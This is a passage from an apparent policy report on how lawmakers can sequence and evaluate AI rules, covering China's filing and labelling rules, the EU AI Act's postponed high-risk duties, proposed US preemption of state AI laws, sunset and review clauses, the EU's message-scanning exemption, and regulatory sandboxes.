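There is good evidence that the drafters reused earlier rules. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had a leading role throughout. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) reports that it issued the deep synthesis rule with two ministries and the generative AI rule with six other bodies. The recommendation rule created a filing system for services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people, and the next two rules applied similar tests. The generative AI rule refers providers to the recommendation rule for filing and to the deep synthesis rule for labels. The labelling rule sets out in detail the labels that the deep synthesis rule had required in general terms. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that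 the labelling rule also covers platforms that distribute synthetic content and forbids people to remove or alter the labels maliciously.

In the climate model's terms, the early rules mainly lowered the expertise barrier. The filing system gave officials information about companies' algorithms and practice in handling it. A Chinese regulator issuing administrative rules needs no parliamentary majority, so building a coalition matters less than in Germany or California. The cross-references show that officials borrowed from earlier texts, but not that the regulator needed the earlier rules to write the generative AI rule or had learned what they achieved.

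The timing of China's AI rules suggests that evidence about the earlier ones did not shape the later ones. The regulator issued the deep synthesis rule in December 2022, nine months after the recommendation rule took effect, and the generative AI rule in July 2023, six months after the deep synthesis rule took effect. New technology explains that pace better, since the first draft on generative AI appeared in April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT. Officials did soften the final version in response to criticism, but they were responding to comments on the draft rather than to evidence from a rule in force.

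The Chinese government does not appear to have published a formal evaluation of any of the four rules, though it may have conducted internal ones. The generative AI measures are labelled "interim" in their title and "exploratory" in the comparison of the three rules. These labels mean the rule is open to revision, but they don't require anyone to measure its effects. Meanwhile, some duties have moved into higher-ranking law. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 1 January 2026 added AI provisions on ethics standards, risk monitoring and safety assessments to the national Cybersecurity Law. The government has planned a general AI law since 2023 but has not enacted one.

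Labelling offered the best chance to measure an earlier rule's effects. The labelling rule took effect in September 2025, more than two and a half years after the deep synthesis rule. In between, researchers could have sampled synthetic videos on Chinese platforms each month and counted how many carried a label. They would have learned how well the deep synthesis rule's general duty worked and had a baseline for the labelling rule's detailed one. But both rules applied nationwide, so evaluators would have had no comparison group and would have had to rely on whether the share of labelled videos jumped when the labelling rule began.

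## Moratoria and postponed start dates

Legislators can deliberately create a gap between rules, though as far as outsiders can tell, China did not leave the long gap between its two labelling rules in order to collect evidence. A moratorium legally bars the adoption or enforcement of rules for a set period. One authority usually imposes it on another, as when Congress forbids an agency or the states to regulate. A postponed start date leaves a finished law in place but delays its duties. A milder version, the grace period, lets the duties begin on time but suspends the fines.

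Postponed duties begin on the new start date unless legislators act again, whereas regulators can make rules again once a moratorium ends but may need years to write one.

When a law's start date is postponed, researchers can use the extra time to measure the outcome the law is supposed to change, which gives them the baseline that evaluators of NetzDG and the DSA lacked. During a moratorium, they can study how well existing law works, unless the moratorium also suspends rules already in force. Supporters often describe a delay as time to learn, but that requires someone to do the measuring, so it is fair to ask what was measured during the delay, and by whom.

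### The EU's high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, whose providers must manage risks, keep technical documentation and show that the system meets the Act's requirements. High-risk systems include stand-alone software in sensitive fields, such as programs that sort CVs, score exams or rate borrowers, and AI safety components in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. The original Act staggered its start dates over two and a half years, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed some of them.

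| Duty or ban | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight banned practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
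| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due. The official reasons were that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that firms can follow to show compliance, and that member states were late in setting up their authorities. The EU argued that keeping the date would have raised costs too much. Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) gives the purpose of the postponement as "to prevent legal uncertainty".

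The amendment's preamble also states that experience with the parts of the Act already in force can inform the parts still to come. But the experience it cites consists of delayed standards, delayed authorities and a heavier compliance burden than expected. According to Jean Monnet Saar, a European law site, the Commission based its specific amendments on problems that stakeholders raised in workshops. Workshops are a reasonable way to find out whether firms are ready, but they provide no evidence about whether the bans of February 2025 had reduced the practices they prohibit. The EU added another ban without waiting for such evidence, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview now lists nine prohibited practices.

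There is still a reasonable argument that the delay will make the Act easier to evaluate. Caroli points out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that the Act could have applied without the standards, which are voluntary, but cannot work without national enforcement bodies. The head of an association of testing companies told Euronews (2025) that many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming these bodies. New York City's hiring law has shown that evaluators can learn little when enforcement is weak.

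Legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo is unconvinced by the delay, writing in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". She thinks the Act's main faults lie in its design. The standards are meant to serve fields as different as healthcare, law enforcement and education, and few of the bodies that certify products can run assessments under several EU laws at once. A firm that could not comply in 2026 because it lacked a standard may still lack one when the new date arrives. Her "only" is a little harsh, since the amendment also lets certifiers use one application for several laws. She acknowledges this change but expects it to help only if there are enough qualified certifiers. She praises the new ban on sexual images because it addresses a specific, demonstrable problem.

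Under the Commission's first proposal, in November 2025, the duties would have begun some months after the Commission confirmed that standards and guidance were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and the national governments dropped that condition and made the latest dates the start dates. Firms gained fixed dates to plan for, but if the standards are late again in 2027, lawmakers will have to decide on another postponement.

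### What the EU will know when the duties begin

The amendment postponed the duties but did not change the Act's review timetable. Under the European Commission's *Article 112*, the first broad reports are due on 2 August 2028 and a full review a year later. On the original dates, the first reports could have drawn on two years of experience with stand-alone high-risk systems. They can now draw on eight months, and the duties for AI in products will begin on the day the reports are due.

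The reports must give particular attention to the resources of national authorities, the fines they have imposed, the standards adopted, and the number of firms entering the market. A count of new firms, like the counts of new apps after the GDPR, would mean little without figures from earlier years. None of these four items would show whether hiring software wrongly rejects fewer people. The Commission must take effects on health, safety and fundamental rights into account when it proposes changes, but the article does not require anyone to measure those effects before the duties begin.

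Researchers could use the sixteen extra months to collect the missing baseline. They could send pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name or sex through the hiring tools on sale in several member states, then repeat the test after December 2027. The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank in Berlin, expects the Commission's Digital Fitness Check in the first quarter of 2027. That is too early to assess the high-risk duties, but it would be a convenient time to start recording baselines. They would be imperfect, because firms had already spent two years preparing for August 2026.

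The delay also changes which systems the law covers. A high-risk system on the market before the start date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and later copies of the same model share the exemption. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Firms therefore have sixteen more months to launch exempt products, and some incentive to launch before the start date. An evaluator could compare exempt systems with covered ones, but part of any difference will come from firms' choices about which products to launch early.

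Philip Haynes, in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, reports that large technology companies lobbied for the postponement, while some civil society groups saw it as a retreat from hard-won rights. FEDIL, the Luxembourg business federation, has been reminding its members that the Act's transparency duties did start in August 2026. Until the end of 2027, the Commission can study the effects of those duties largely without interference from the postponed rules, for example by testing how many customer-service chatbots disclose that they are AI.

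### The proposed bar on American state laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing most of their laws on AI and automated decisions for ten years. In the Senate, supporters tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, and a compromise to shorten it to five years collapsed. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

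Republican leaders tried again that November to bar state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The Center for American Progress's *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* said they were considering adding the bar to the annual defence bill, which Congress passed without it. In December President Trump issued an executive order seeking a "minimally burdensome" national framework, though an executive order cannot itself repeal state law. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) connects this effort with Trump's demand for "one Federal Standard".

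The most developed attempt was the Great American AI Act, which would override state AI laws for three years. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft on 4 June 2026. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported no consensus in Congress and a president still opposed to regulation, and News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) forecast no major AI law before the November elections. Democrats then won both chambers and take over in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the mixture of state laws to survive, with a federal standard possible. By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted a bar on state AI laws.

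Supporters of a bar often call it a learning period. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed one for AI in 2024 and cited Congress's bar on passenger-safety rules for private spaceflight as a precedent. National Law Review's *The Perils of Premature AI Regulation* (2025) gives a fuller version of the case:

- Product liability, privacy, contract and intellectual property law already cover AI, so lawmakers should find out where those laws fall short before writing new ones.
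- Nobody yet knows which uses of AI will matter most, and rules based on today's models may favour today's designs.
- Many states lack the staff to write and enforce complicated technical rules.
- Laws that differ from state to state make a patchwork and, as Dickinson and Frazier also argue, are hard to remove.

Another part of the patchwork argument is that a developer can't easily build a different model for each state, so the strictest state may end up setting the rules for all fifty.

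The article cites research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo to illustrate how even familiar law can go wrong. They found that innovation in medical implants fell sharply when the companies supplying the polymers faced a surge in liability. Galasso and Luo could estimate this hidden harm because the surge largely spared other medical devices, which they used as a comparison group. A nationwide bar on state regulation removes such comparisons. If no state may regulate AI in hiring, for example, researchers can't compare hiring in states with and without those rules.

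The 2025 House proposal for a ten-year moratorium would also have barred states and cities from enforcing AI laws they had already passed, probably including New York City's hiring law. It ordered no study of AI's harms and no report at the end of the ten years. The proposal was close to the opposite of sequencing, because it would have held off new rules while preventing anyone from learning about the effects of existing ones.

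The amount of evidence lost to a bar depends on the kind of law it blocks. A frontier developer that changes its safety practices to comply with California's SB 53 changes them everywhere, so other states are poor comparison groups and barring similar laws would deprive researchers of little evidence. Laws on employers, landlords or hospitals apply mainly where those organisations operate, so researchers can study them by comparing states. The spillover argument for a bar is also weakest for these laws.

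The 2026 draft could more plausibly be called a learning period, because its requirements for frontier developers would produce evidence during the three years, at least about frontier models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists these requirements, which include transparency, reports of critical safety incidents, whistleblower protection, and a role for independent organisations that verify safety. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the sponsors themselves base their case on uniformity and bipartisan support.

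*Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (Route Fifty, 2026) reports that state lawmakers feared the draft would cost them the power to mitigate AI's worst effects. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) quotes a safety group that thought the federal duties too weak for the dangers of advanced AI. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good because it overrides too much state law. A narrower clause that preempted only state laws on frontier developers would meet much of that objection and leave researchers most of their comparison groups.

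### Twenty-three years of learning about spaceflight

Congress set a precedent for regulatory moratoria in December 2004 with the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act. The act let the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) license private flights with people on board, but barred it from regulating a vehicle's design or operation to protect them. The FAA could still restrict a feature or practice that had killed or seriously injured someone on board, or nearly had, and it kept its power to protect people on the ground. Operators must tell passengers in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe, and passengers fly at their own risk.

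The bar was supposed to last eight years. Congress has kept extending it.

| When Congress acted | New end of the bar |
|---|---|
| December 2004 | December 2012 |
| February 2012 | 1 October 2015 |
| September 2015 | 1 April 2016 |
| November 2015 | 1 October 2023 |
| September 2023 to spring 2024, in several short steps | May 2024 |
| May 2024 | 1 January 2028 |

The original reasoning was sound, because in 2004 there was almost no experience of private spaceflight, and detailed rules might have locked in designs before engineers had tried the alternatives. But the learning period gave regulators little to learn from at first, since no privately operated American vehicle carried anyone to space in the eight years after the Act passed. Regular passenger flights began only in 2021.

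The clearest lesson came from the October 2014 breakup of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo, which killed the co-pilot during a test flight. Federal investigators found that he had unlocked the tail-braking system too early, and that the builder had not designed the craft to withstand a single human mistake. They would have investigated the crash with or without the moratorium. The FAA published recommended safety practices a few weeks before the crash and revised them in 2023, but companies are free to ignore them.

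The November 2015 extension required an independent review, due by the end of 2022, of whether the industry and the FAA were ready for regulation, as well as regular reports on voluntary industry standards. In April 2023 the RAND Corporation, which carried out the review, described slow progress on the standards and recommended that Congress let the bar expire that October. Congress instead extended it, first through stopgap bills meant mainly to keep the government and the FAA running, and then until 2028.

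Defenders of the bar can reply that the industry grew, that no passenger had died on a licensed flight by the time of the 2024 extension, and that the FAA used the time to convene a committee of companies to advise on future rules. The safety record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a vehicle that killed its passengers on 6 per cent of flights would still have roughly a one in twenty chance of completing fifty flights without a death.

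The bar on spaceflight passenger-safety rules was originally set for eight years, but by January 2028 it will have lasted 23. Even then, no rule will take effect automatically, because the FAA would first have to propose one and consult on it. Companies that prefer no rules have therefore had little reason to speed up work on the standards that might take the place of rules.

### South Korea and Colorado

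South Korea's grace period rules out fines under the AI Basic Act until at least late January 2027, and the government has set no end date. Fines are capped at 30 million won, roughly $20,000, so the grace period spares firms bad publicity more than money. Because the duties already apply, officials could use the period to see which provisions firms fail to understand. But the government said it would hold back investigations except in serious cases, so it will mostly hear from firms that ask for help and, as happened in New York, get little information about firms that ignore the law.

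Colorado's AI Act was to apply from 1 February 2026. In a special session in August 2025, legislators failed to agree on changes and postponed the date to 30 June 2026 without ordering a study. A further postponement moved it to 1 January 2027. As passed in 2024, the Act covered AI used in decisions about jobs, housing and loans. Part of a baseline already exists for loans because federal law requires lenders to publish data on mortgage applications, including the applicant's race and the outcome. Researchers could use this data to compare Colorado with other states before and after the start date. Nobody publishes comparable data on rejected job applicants, but officials could have collected some during the nearly three years of waiting.

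### When a delay produces knowledge

Lawmakers can learn from a delay if four things are in place before it begins: a baseline, a named evaluator, a date for the report, and a default that applies if nobody acts.

Researchers have to measure the baseline before firms start to adapt. For the AI Act, the best time was before 2024, and data from each later year give a less accurate picture of the world without the Act.

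The evaluator needs funding and a right to the data, and it should not be a body that needs the delay to finish its own work. The European Commission will write the reports on the AI Act, although it asked for the postponement and is responsible for much of the guidance. An outside evaluator could still be ignored, as RAND was, but legislators would at least have to overrule a published recommendation.

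The report should be due early enough for lawmakers to act on its findings. The EU took nearly eight months to adopt its amendment after the Commission proposed it. Lawmakers would therefore need new evidence by about April 2027 to revise the stand-alone duties before December 2027. The first reports under Article 112 are due more than a year after that April date.

If a rule is postponed until evidence arrives, firms that oppose it gain by withholding data. A fixed start date gives those firms a reason to produce evidence against the rule, but it could also put a badly drafted rule into effect because a report was late. Legislatures can still postpone a fixed date, as the EU did with six days left. An automatic start can only make further delay visible by requiring lawmakers to vote for it, and this works better in a separate bill than in a funding law that must pass the same week.

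If firms lack standards and governments lack inspectors, postponing a rule can be worthwhile even if nobody learns anything about its effects. The delay should then last as long as it takes to write the standards and hire the inspectors.

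## Review clauses and sunset clauses

Review clauses and sunset clauses set a date for judging a law that already applies, whereas postponement allows more time before a law applies. A review clause requires an evaluation by that date, and the law stays in force whatever the evaluators find. A sunset clause ends the law on that date unless the legislature renews it. Some American states also have a general sunset law, which schedules many agencies or regulations to expire.

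| | Review clause | Sunset clause | General sunset law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the evaluation | A date in the law | The approaching expiry, if anything does | A rotating schedule |
| Who evaluates | Usually the government body responsible for the law | Whoever the legislature asks | A standing commission with its own staff |
| With what data | Reports that the law requires, plus surveys | The same, if the law requires any | The agency's self-evaluation, staff analysis and hearings |
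| If nobody acts | The law continues | The law lapses | The agency closes or the regulation lapses |

Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) uses Texas to explain general sunset provisions. Each agency first evaluates itself. The staff of the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission then do their own analysis of the agency's performance, its costs and whether the state still needs it, and the commission holds public hearings. A single sunset clause may set an expiry date without requiring any evaluation or hearings.

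### What the default changes

According to Fagan (2013), in *After the sunset*, the difference between a permanent law and a temporary one is the default rule of termination. The default determines which side has to find a majority. In a legislature of 100, suppose 45 members want to keep a law, 40 want to repeal it, and 15 will vote only for an amended version that neither side accepts. A bill needs 51 votes, so none passes. The law then continues if it has a review clause and lapses if it has a sunset clause, even though the members' opinions and the evidence are the same in both cases.

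A review clause puts little pressure on anyone, including the evaluators. A 2018 EU directive requires governments to test whether new rules for professions are proportionate. Six years later, the European Commission (2024) reported that a full evaluation was premature, and the directive stayed in force. The Commission's reason was that it was still taking action against governments that had not correctly written the directive into national law.

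American agencies have to review many of their own regulations. Frazier's *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* reports that nine federal agencies analysed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very few. A later study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies found that the agencies revised, clarified or removed text 90 per cent of the time. Frazier infers that legislators probably get statutes wrong often too. But the 90 per cent includes mere clarifications, and agencies may have picked regulations that they already wanted to change.

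### American states and the threat of expiry

Colorado passed one of the first comprehensive sunset laws in 1976, and many states followed. By the 1990s several had repealed their laws or replaced them with milder audits. The Mercatus Center listed ten states with comprehensive sunset reviews in 2010, including Florida, which abolished its law the next year.

*An iridescent sunset* (2025), by Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt, is the most ambitious attempt to measure what state sunset laws achieved. Quandt summarises it for the Archbridge Institute. The paper uses yearly state data from 1963 to 2022. Because states adopted sunset laws in different years, Jones and Quandt could compare states that had one with states that had not yet adopted one or never did, a staggered form of difference-in-differences. They also built synthetic controls from other states.

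Real GDP per head was on average about 27 per cent, or roughly $9,000, higher within ten years of a sunset law's adoption, and the gains tapered off after about five years. The Cicero Institute's *Do Sunset Laws Actually Work?* gives a range of 27 to 60 per cent for laws that put agencies on a schedule. Quandt works for the institute, which campaigns on state policy.

These effects are too large to take at face value. A gain of 27 per cent over ten years means about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth a year, more than the usual growth rate of American incomes. Reviewing state agencies seems unlikely to more than double growth. Oil may explain part of the result, since Alaska, Louisiana, Oklahoma, Texas and Wyoming all had sunset laws of some kind and grew richer when oil prices rose in the late 1970s. When Jones and Quandt dropped states that lacked a good match, the average effect became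 meaningfully smaller, and the estimates for some groups of adopters were negative.

The evidence that a credible threat of expiry produces gains comes mainly from Tennessee, where administrative rules have expired within a year since 1991 unless the legislature renews them. The state's GDP per head rose about $3,000 above that of its synthetic control. The estimates for New Hampshire and Utah, which also put rules on a schedule, were positive but inconclusive. This evidence is suggestive at best, because one state's success could have many causes.

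Jones and Quandt think the gains came from clearing out a backlog of useless agencies and rules. Later reviews achieved less, partly because agencies learned how to survive them. If they are right, the result has limited relevance to AI, where most laws are too new to form a backlog. The result also doesn't show whether the reviewers measured what any particular law had done.

### Temporary laws in Israel

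Legislators often choose an expiry date for reasons unrelated to evidence. In *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, the law professor Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov reports that temporary laws rose from 3.49 per cent of all laws in Israel's first Knesset (parliament) to 15.41 per cent in the nineteenth. Scholars had expected legislatures to treat such laws as experiments, evaluating them and then improving or dropping them. He found that what legislators did differed significantly from that theory.

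He also found that most of the temporary laws had expired, contrary to the common belief that legislatures always renew them. But an expiry doesn't show that anyone evaluated the law, because the emergency behind it may have passed.

Temporary laws are attractive partly because they are easier to pass. Shomrim's *The political turmoil* reports that they meet less opposition, and a former Labor member complained that they had come to replace lasting reform. Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit, in *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation*, argue that legislators should not use an expiry date merely to win over a bill's opponents. Opponents who accept a bad law because it will be reviewed gain little if nobody collects the data for the review.

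### Scanning messages for child abuse material

The EU's temporary exemption for scanning private messages had an expiry date and a reporting requirement, but the reported data were still inadequate. Companies such as Google and Meta had long scanned messages voluntarily for child sexual abuse material. In December 2020, EU rules on the confidentiality of communications, which had applied to telephone companies, began to cover messaging and webmail. In July 2021 the EU passed an exemption allowing scanning to continue until August 2024 while lawmakers worked on a permanent law.

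Companies had to report each year on what they scanned, found and got wrong. Member states had to state how many reports their police received, how many children were identified and how many people were convicted. The Commission then had to assess whether the intrusion on everyone's privacy was proportionate.

In its first report, in December 2023, the European Commission said the data were insufficient for definitive conclusions on that question, and it could not clearly link convictions to the companies' reports. It nevertheless found no sign that the exemption was disproportionate and concluded that the law appeared effective. It had proposed an extension nineteen days before the report came out, and in April 2024 the EU extended the exemption to 3 April 2026.

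The second report, the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025), found the same problems. The table compares its national figures for 2024 with those from NCMEC, the American clearing house that receives most companies' reports and forwards them to the police.

| | Reports, by the country's count | Reports, by NCMEC's count | Children identified |
|---|---|---|---|
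| Austria | 18,276 | 17,425 | 6 |
| Bulgaria | 71,187 | 30,684 | 60 |
| Germany | 205,728 | 197,201 | 19,344 |
| Greece | 123 | 16,737 | 14 |
| Italy | 9,001 | 75,274 | 500 |
| Portugal | none supplied | 24,707 | none supplied |
| Spain | none supplied | 68,733 | none supplied |
| All member states | 708,894 | 950,817 | no reliable total |

Some gaps can be explained. Bulgaria, for example, also counted reports from a network of hotlines. But Poland counted 145 reports in 2022, when NCMEC counted 235,310. The figures for children are even harder to use. Austria counted only children whom police had identified from NCMEC's reports, while Germany included victims in cases unrelated to the internet. Germany also said it could not produce the required statistics because voluntary scanning had no legal basis, so a dispute over the law's meaning left less evidence about its effects.

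The companies' error rates were not comparable either. Meta divided the items it restored after appeals by all the items it acted on, which gave 0.12 per cent for 2024. This method misses wrongly removed items whose owners never appealed. Yubo, a social app for young people, counted cases its software flagged as grooming but its moderators rejected, which gave 13 per cent. The Commission adopted a standard reporting form only in November 2024, more than three years after the exemption began, and none of the five companies used it.

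Even complete counts would not have shown whether the exemption protected children. Reports about the EU fell by about 30 per cent in 2024, while reports of grooming more than tripled. NCMEC attributes part of the fall to messaging services that stopped scanning after adopting end-to-end encryption, which hides messages from the provider. A fall in reports can therefore reflect less detection rather than less abuse. There was also no baseline, because scanning had begun years before the exemption.

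The Commission again called the data "insufficient to provide a definitive answer" on proportionality, and again saw no indication that the exemption was disproportionate. Poor data would give no such indication even if the exemption were disproportionate. The Commission's better argument was that thousands of children had been identified and millions of images removed from circulation. It also reasonably refused to set a number of rescued children that would justify the intrusion. Those points support keeping the exemption, but the Commission could have made them without any of the statistics.

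### The lapse of April 2026

On 19 December 2025, fifteen weeks before the exemption expired, the Commission proposed extending it by two years. Parliament wanted a narrower exemption that ran only to August 2027. Talks with the member states failed, and on 26 March Parliament rejected the proposal by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). The exemption expired on 3 April.

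Lobbying intensified as the deadline approached. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that opposes mass scanning, blames the Commission for proposing the extension so late and the member states for refusing every safeguard. EDRi's *Did the EU Parliament really vote not to protect children online?* (2026) adds that four Commissioners wrote to all members of Parliament the night before the vote. On the other side, PPC Land reported that 247 organisations concerned with children's rights issued a joint statement two days before the expiry. The arguments were about privacy, child safety and blame, so the Commission's statistics could not have settled them.

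The day after the exemption expired, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap announced that they would keep scanning (Agence Europe, *Four internet giants will continue to voluntarily detect child sexual abuse material*). Lawyers said in *Platforms face EU legal ‘gray zone’ to continue scanning* (Tar, 2026) that the companies now faced a higher risk of legal challenges. Companies could avoid the risk of breaking the law by stopping, but they might then miss abuse. EDRi thinks that companies had never had more than "the illusion of legal certainty", because the exemption lifted one prohibition without giving them a basis for scanning under the GDPR.

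Researchers learned little from the lapse because the largest companies said they would continue scanning, which made the months without the exemption a poor comparison for the years with it. If companies had stopped, researchers could have estimated how many police investigations depended on scanning, but stopping would have harmed children. Fagan argues more generally that a temporary law can keep affecting behaviour after it ends.

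In July the EU revived the exemption until 3 April 2028. CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* (2026) notes that Parliament's amendments exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. According to the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026), France objected to the exclusion's broad wording but accepted it so that reporting could resume. The sunset clause gave Parliament leverage that a review clause would not have. Only the Commission can propose EU laws, so Parliament could not have started amending a permanent exemption by itself.

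The new text, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), requires member states to supply the same three statistics. The Commission must report within 18 months of the law's entry into force, which means early 2028. That is about two months before the next expiry, and fifteen weeks were not enough for the last renewal. According to the preamble, the exemption should last until the permanent law arrives, so the expiry date was tied to that law rather than to an evaluation of the exemption.

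### Expiry dates in AI laws

The EU's AI Act has review clauses rather than sunset clauses, so no part of it expires if the Commission's reports in 2028 and 2029 are late or highly critical. A review clause also does not prevent legislators from amending a law before the evidence arrives, and EU lawmakers have already changed the Act's timetable.

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect on 1 May 2024 with a repeal date of 1 May 2025. It created a state office for AI policy and required some businesses to tell consumers when they were dealing with generative AI. The legislature's annual session ends in early March, so legislators had about ten months of experience with the act when they postponed the repeal to July 2027 and narrowed the disclosure duties. The deadline made them review the law, but too soon to measure how disclosure had affected consumers.

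The NetzDG studies suggest that a useful sunset period would have to be longer than three years. Andres and Slivko used data from the eighteen months after the law began, and their first results appeared almost four years after it did. A government that prepared its study in advance could be faster, but it would still need about 38 months: eighteen to collect data, twelve to analyze it and eight to pass a bill, the time the EU needed for its AI Act amendment. On that estimate, an AI law that expires after two years, the example Frazier gives in *Avoiding Policy Malpractice in the Age of AI*, would end before the process was complete, although rapid change in AI is a reason for an early expiry date.

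Legislators can also attach an expiry date to a bar on regulation, as Congress did with passenger safety in private spaceflight. This kind of sunset favours regulation, because the bar ends unless legislators renew it. The 2026 draft to override state AI laws for three years would work the same way, but routine renewals could extend it for many more years, as happened with spaceflight.

### Sunrise clauses

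A sunrise clause, unlike a sunset clause, delays the start of a law's enforcement until certain conditions are met. On Frazier's checklist, the agency must have staff and money, officials must have consulted the firms, and the firms must understand how to comply. As an example of what goes wrong otherwise, he cites California's privacy agency, which missed the deadlines for writing its own rules. A court then delayed their enforcement. New York City's hiring law might also have benefited from a sunrise clause, since the city lacked a reliable way to find employers that ignored the law.

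Conditions that delay a law until the state is ready to enforce it do not show whether the law will work. They can also be used to block it. If enforcement cannot begin until an agency has twenty inspectors, opponents who lost the vote on the law can still stop it by winning the vote on the agency's budget. Setting a latest start date prevents this, but the law may then begin without its inspectors. The Commission's original proposal for postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties combined a readiness condition with a latest start date.

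A sunrise clause would be more useful for sequencing if it also required a baseline measurement before the rule took effect. A chatbot law, for example, could require the agency to test how often the leading products refer simulated users in distress to a crisis service before it enforces a duty to make such referrals. Firms could not delay the start by withholding data, because the agency would run the tests itself.

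### Who gains from an expiry date

The main objection to sunset clauses is that they favor people who want no rules at all. Opponents have to win a vote to repeal a permanent law, but they can end a temporary one by blocking its renewal in one chamber or delaying the vote until the law expires. Supporters have to win again at each deadline, and a company with permanent lobbyists can wait for the next one more easily than a group of volunteers can.

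An expiry date can make a law that would otherwise work look like a failure. Suppose a firm would have to spend $3 million changing its systems to comply, or face $1 million a year in expected fines. Complying is cheaper only if the law lasts more than three years, so a firm that expects it to lapse after two will risk the fines. An evaluator then finds little compliance and little effect, and opponents cite the result as a reason not to renew the law.

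Defenders of sunsets reply that lawmakers can tie renewal to published criteria. Frazier suggests that they decide in advance how long the test period will last, what standards legislators will apply and what majority an extension will need, and that university researchers serve as independent evaluators. Manns (2025, *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets*) wants inspectors general, the watchdogs inside American federal agencies, to routinely review the actual costs and benefits of major regulations, and proposes a pilot study to test whether this works.

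For the chatbot duty, a criterion might be that products refer at least 80 per cent of simulated users in distress to a crisis service. With 1,000 test conversations, the evaluator could measure the referral rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. Comparing the result with a baseline would show whether referrals had improved, though something other than the law could have caused the change. If the criterion is in the law and the results are public, opponents will find it harder to claim that nobody knows whether the law works.

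Criteria help only if someone can apply them, and the scanning exemption shows that the most likely answer may be "unknown". A clause therefore has to specify what happens when the data are missing. If firms hold the data, the law should continue until they supply them, because otherwise firms could end the law by withholding the data. If the government holds the data, as member states did with the conviction figures, letting the law lapse would put pressure on the government to report, but people would lose the law's protection because of the government's failure.

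A legislature can always amend its own law, so published criteria cannot bind it, but they can make ignoring the result more embarrassing. A law could also require a recorded vote on the evaluator's report within six months but stay in force until legislators vote to change it. Legislators would still be under pressure to look at the evidence, without the legal gap that companies and police faced in April 2026. Parliament would lose the leverage it had in that dispute, which is a reason to keep true expiry dates for laws that suspend people's rights. Gersen (2007) similarly argues in *Temporary Legislation* that expiry should be the norm only in certain well-defined fields of policy.

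## Regulatory sandboxes and staggered trials

A temporary law still applies to everyone it covers from the first day, so a bad one can do a lot of harm before it expires. Trying a rule on a few firms limits the harm and leaves other firms as a comparison group. Lawmakers who want to test rules this way usually use a regulatory sandbox, a supervised, time-limited scheme in which firms test products under adapted rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) created the first scheme of that name in 2015 for financial technology. By 2021 there were 73 sandboxes in 57 countries (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022, *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*).

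### What a sandbox tests

A firm applies to the FCA's sandbox with a test plan. The FCA admits firms that offer a genuine innovation, would benefit British consumers and need its help. In the first five rounds, from 2016 to 2019, it admitted 118 of 375 applicants. A case officer helps each firm to design the test, protect its customers and work out which rules apply. The firm then offers the product to a limited number of customers for six months and reports regularly to the FCA. It submits a final report, leaves the sandbox and can apply for permanent authorisation.

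The FCA's sandbox procedure consists of application, selection, testing and exit. It does not include the later step that is important for sequencing, in which the rule-maker reads the test reports and decides whether to change a rule.

Most sandboxes test whether a product complies with a rule, though a sandbox could also test whether the rule itself is any good. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *AI regulatory sandboxes* that the aim is to ensure that a firm's system complies with the AI Act and other law before it goes on sale. In its sandbox for educational software, France's data protection authority offered legal and technical advice but no exemption from any rule, according to Ruschemeier's *Thinking Outside the Box*.

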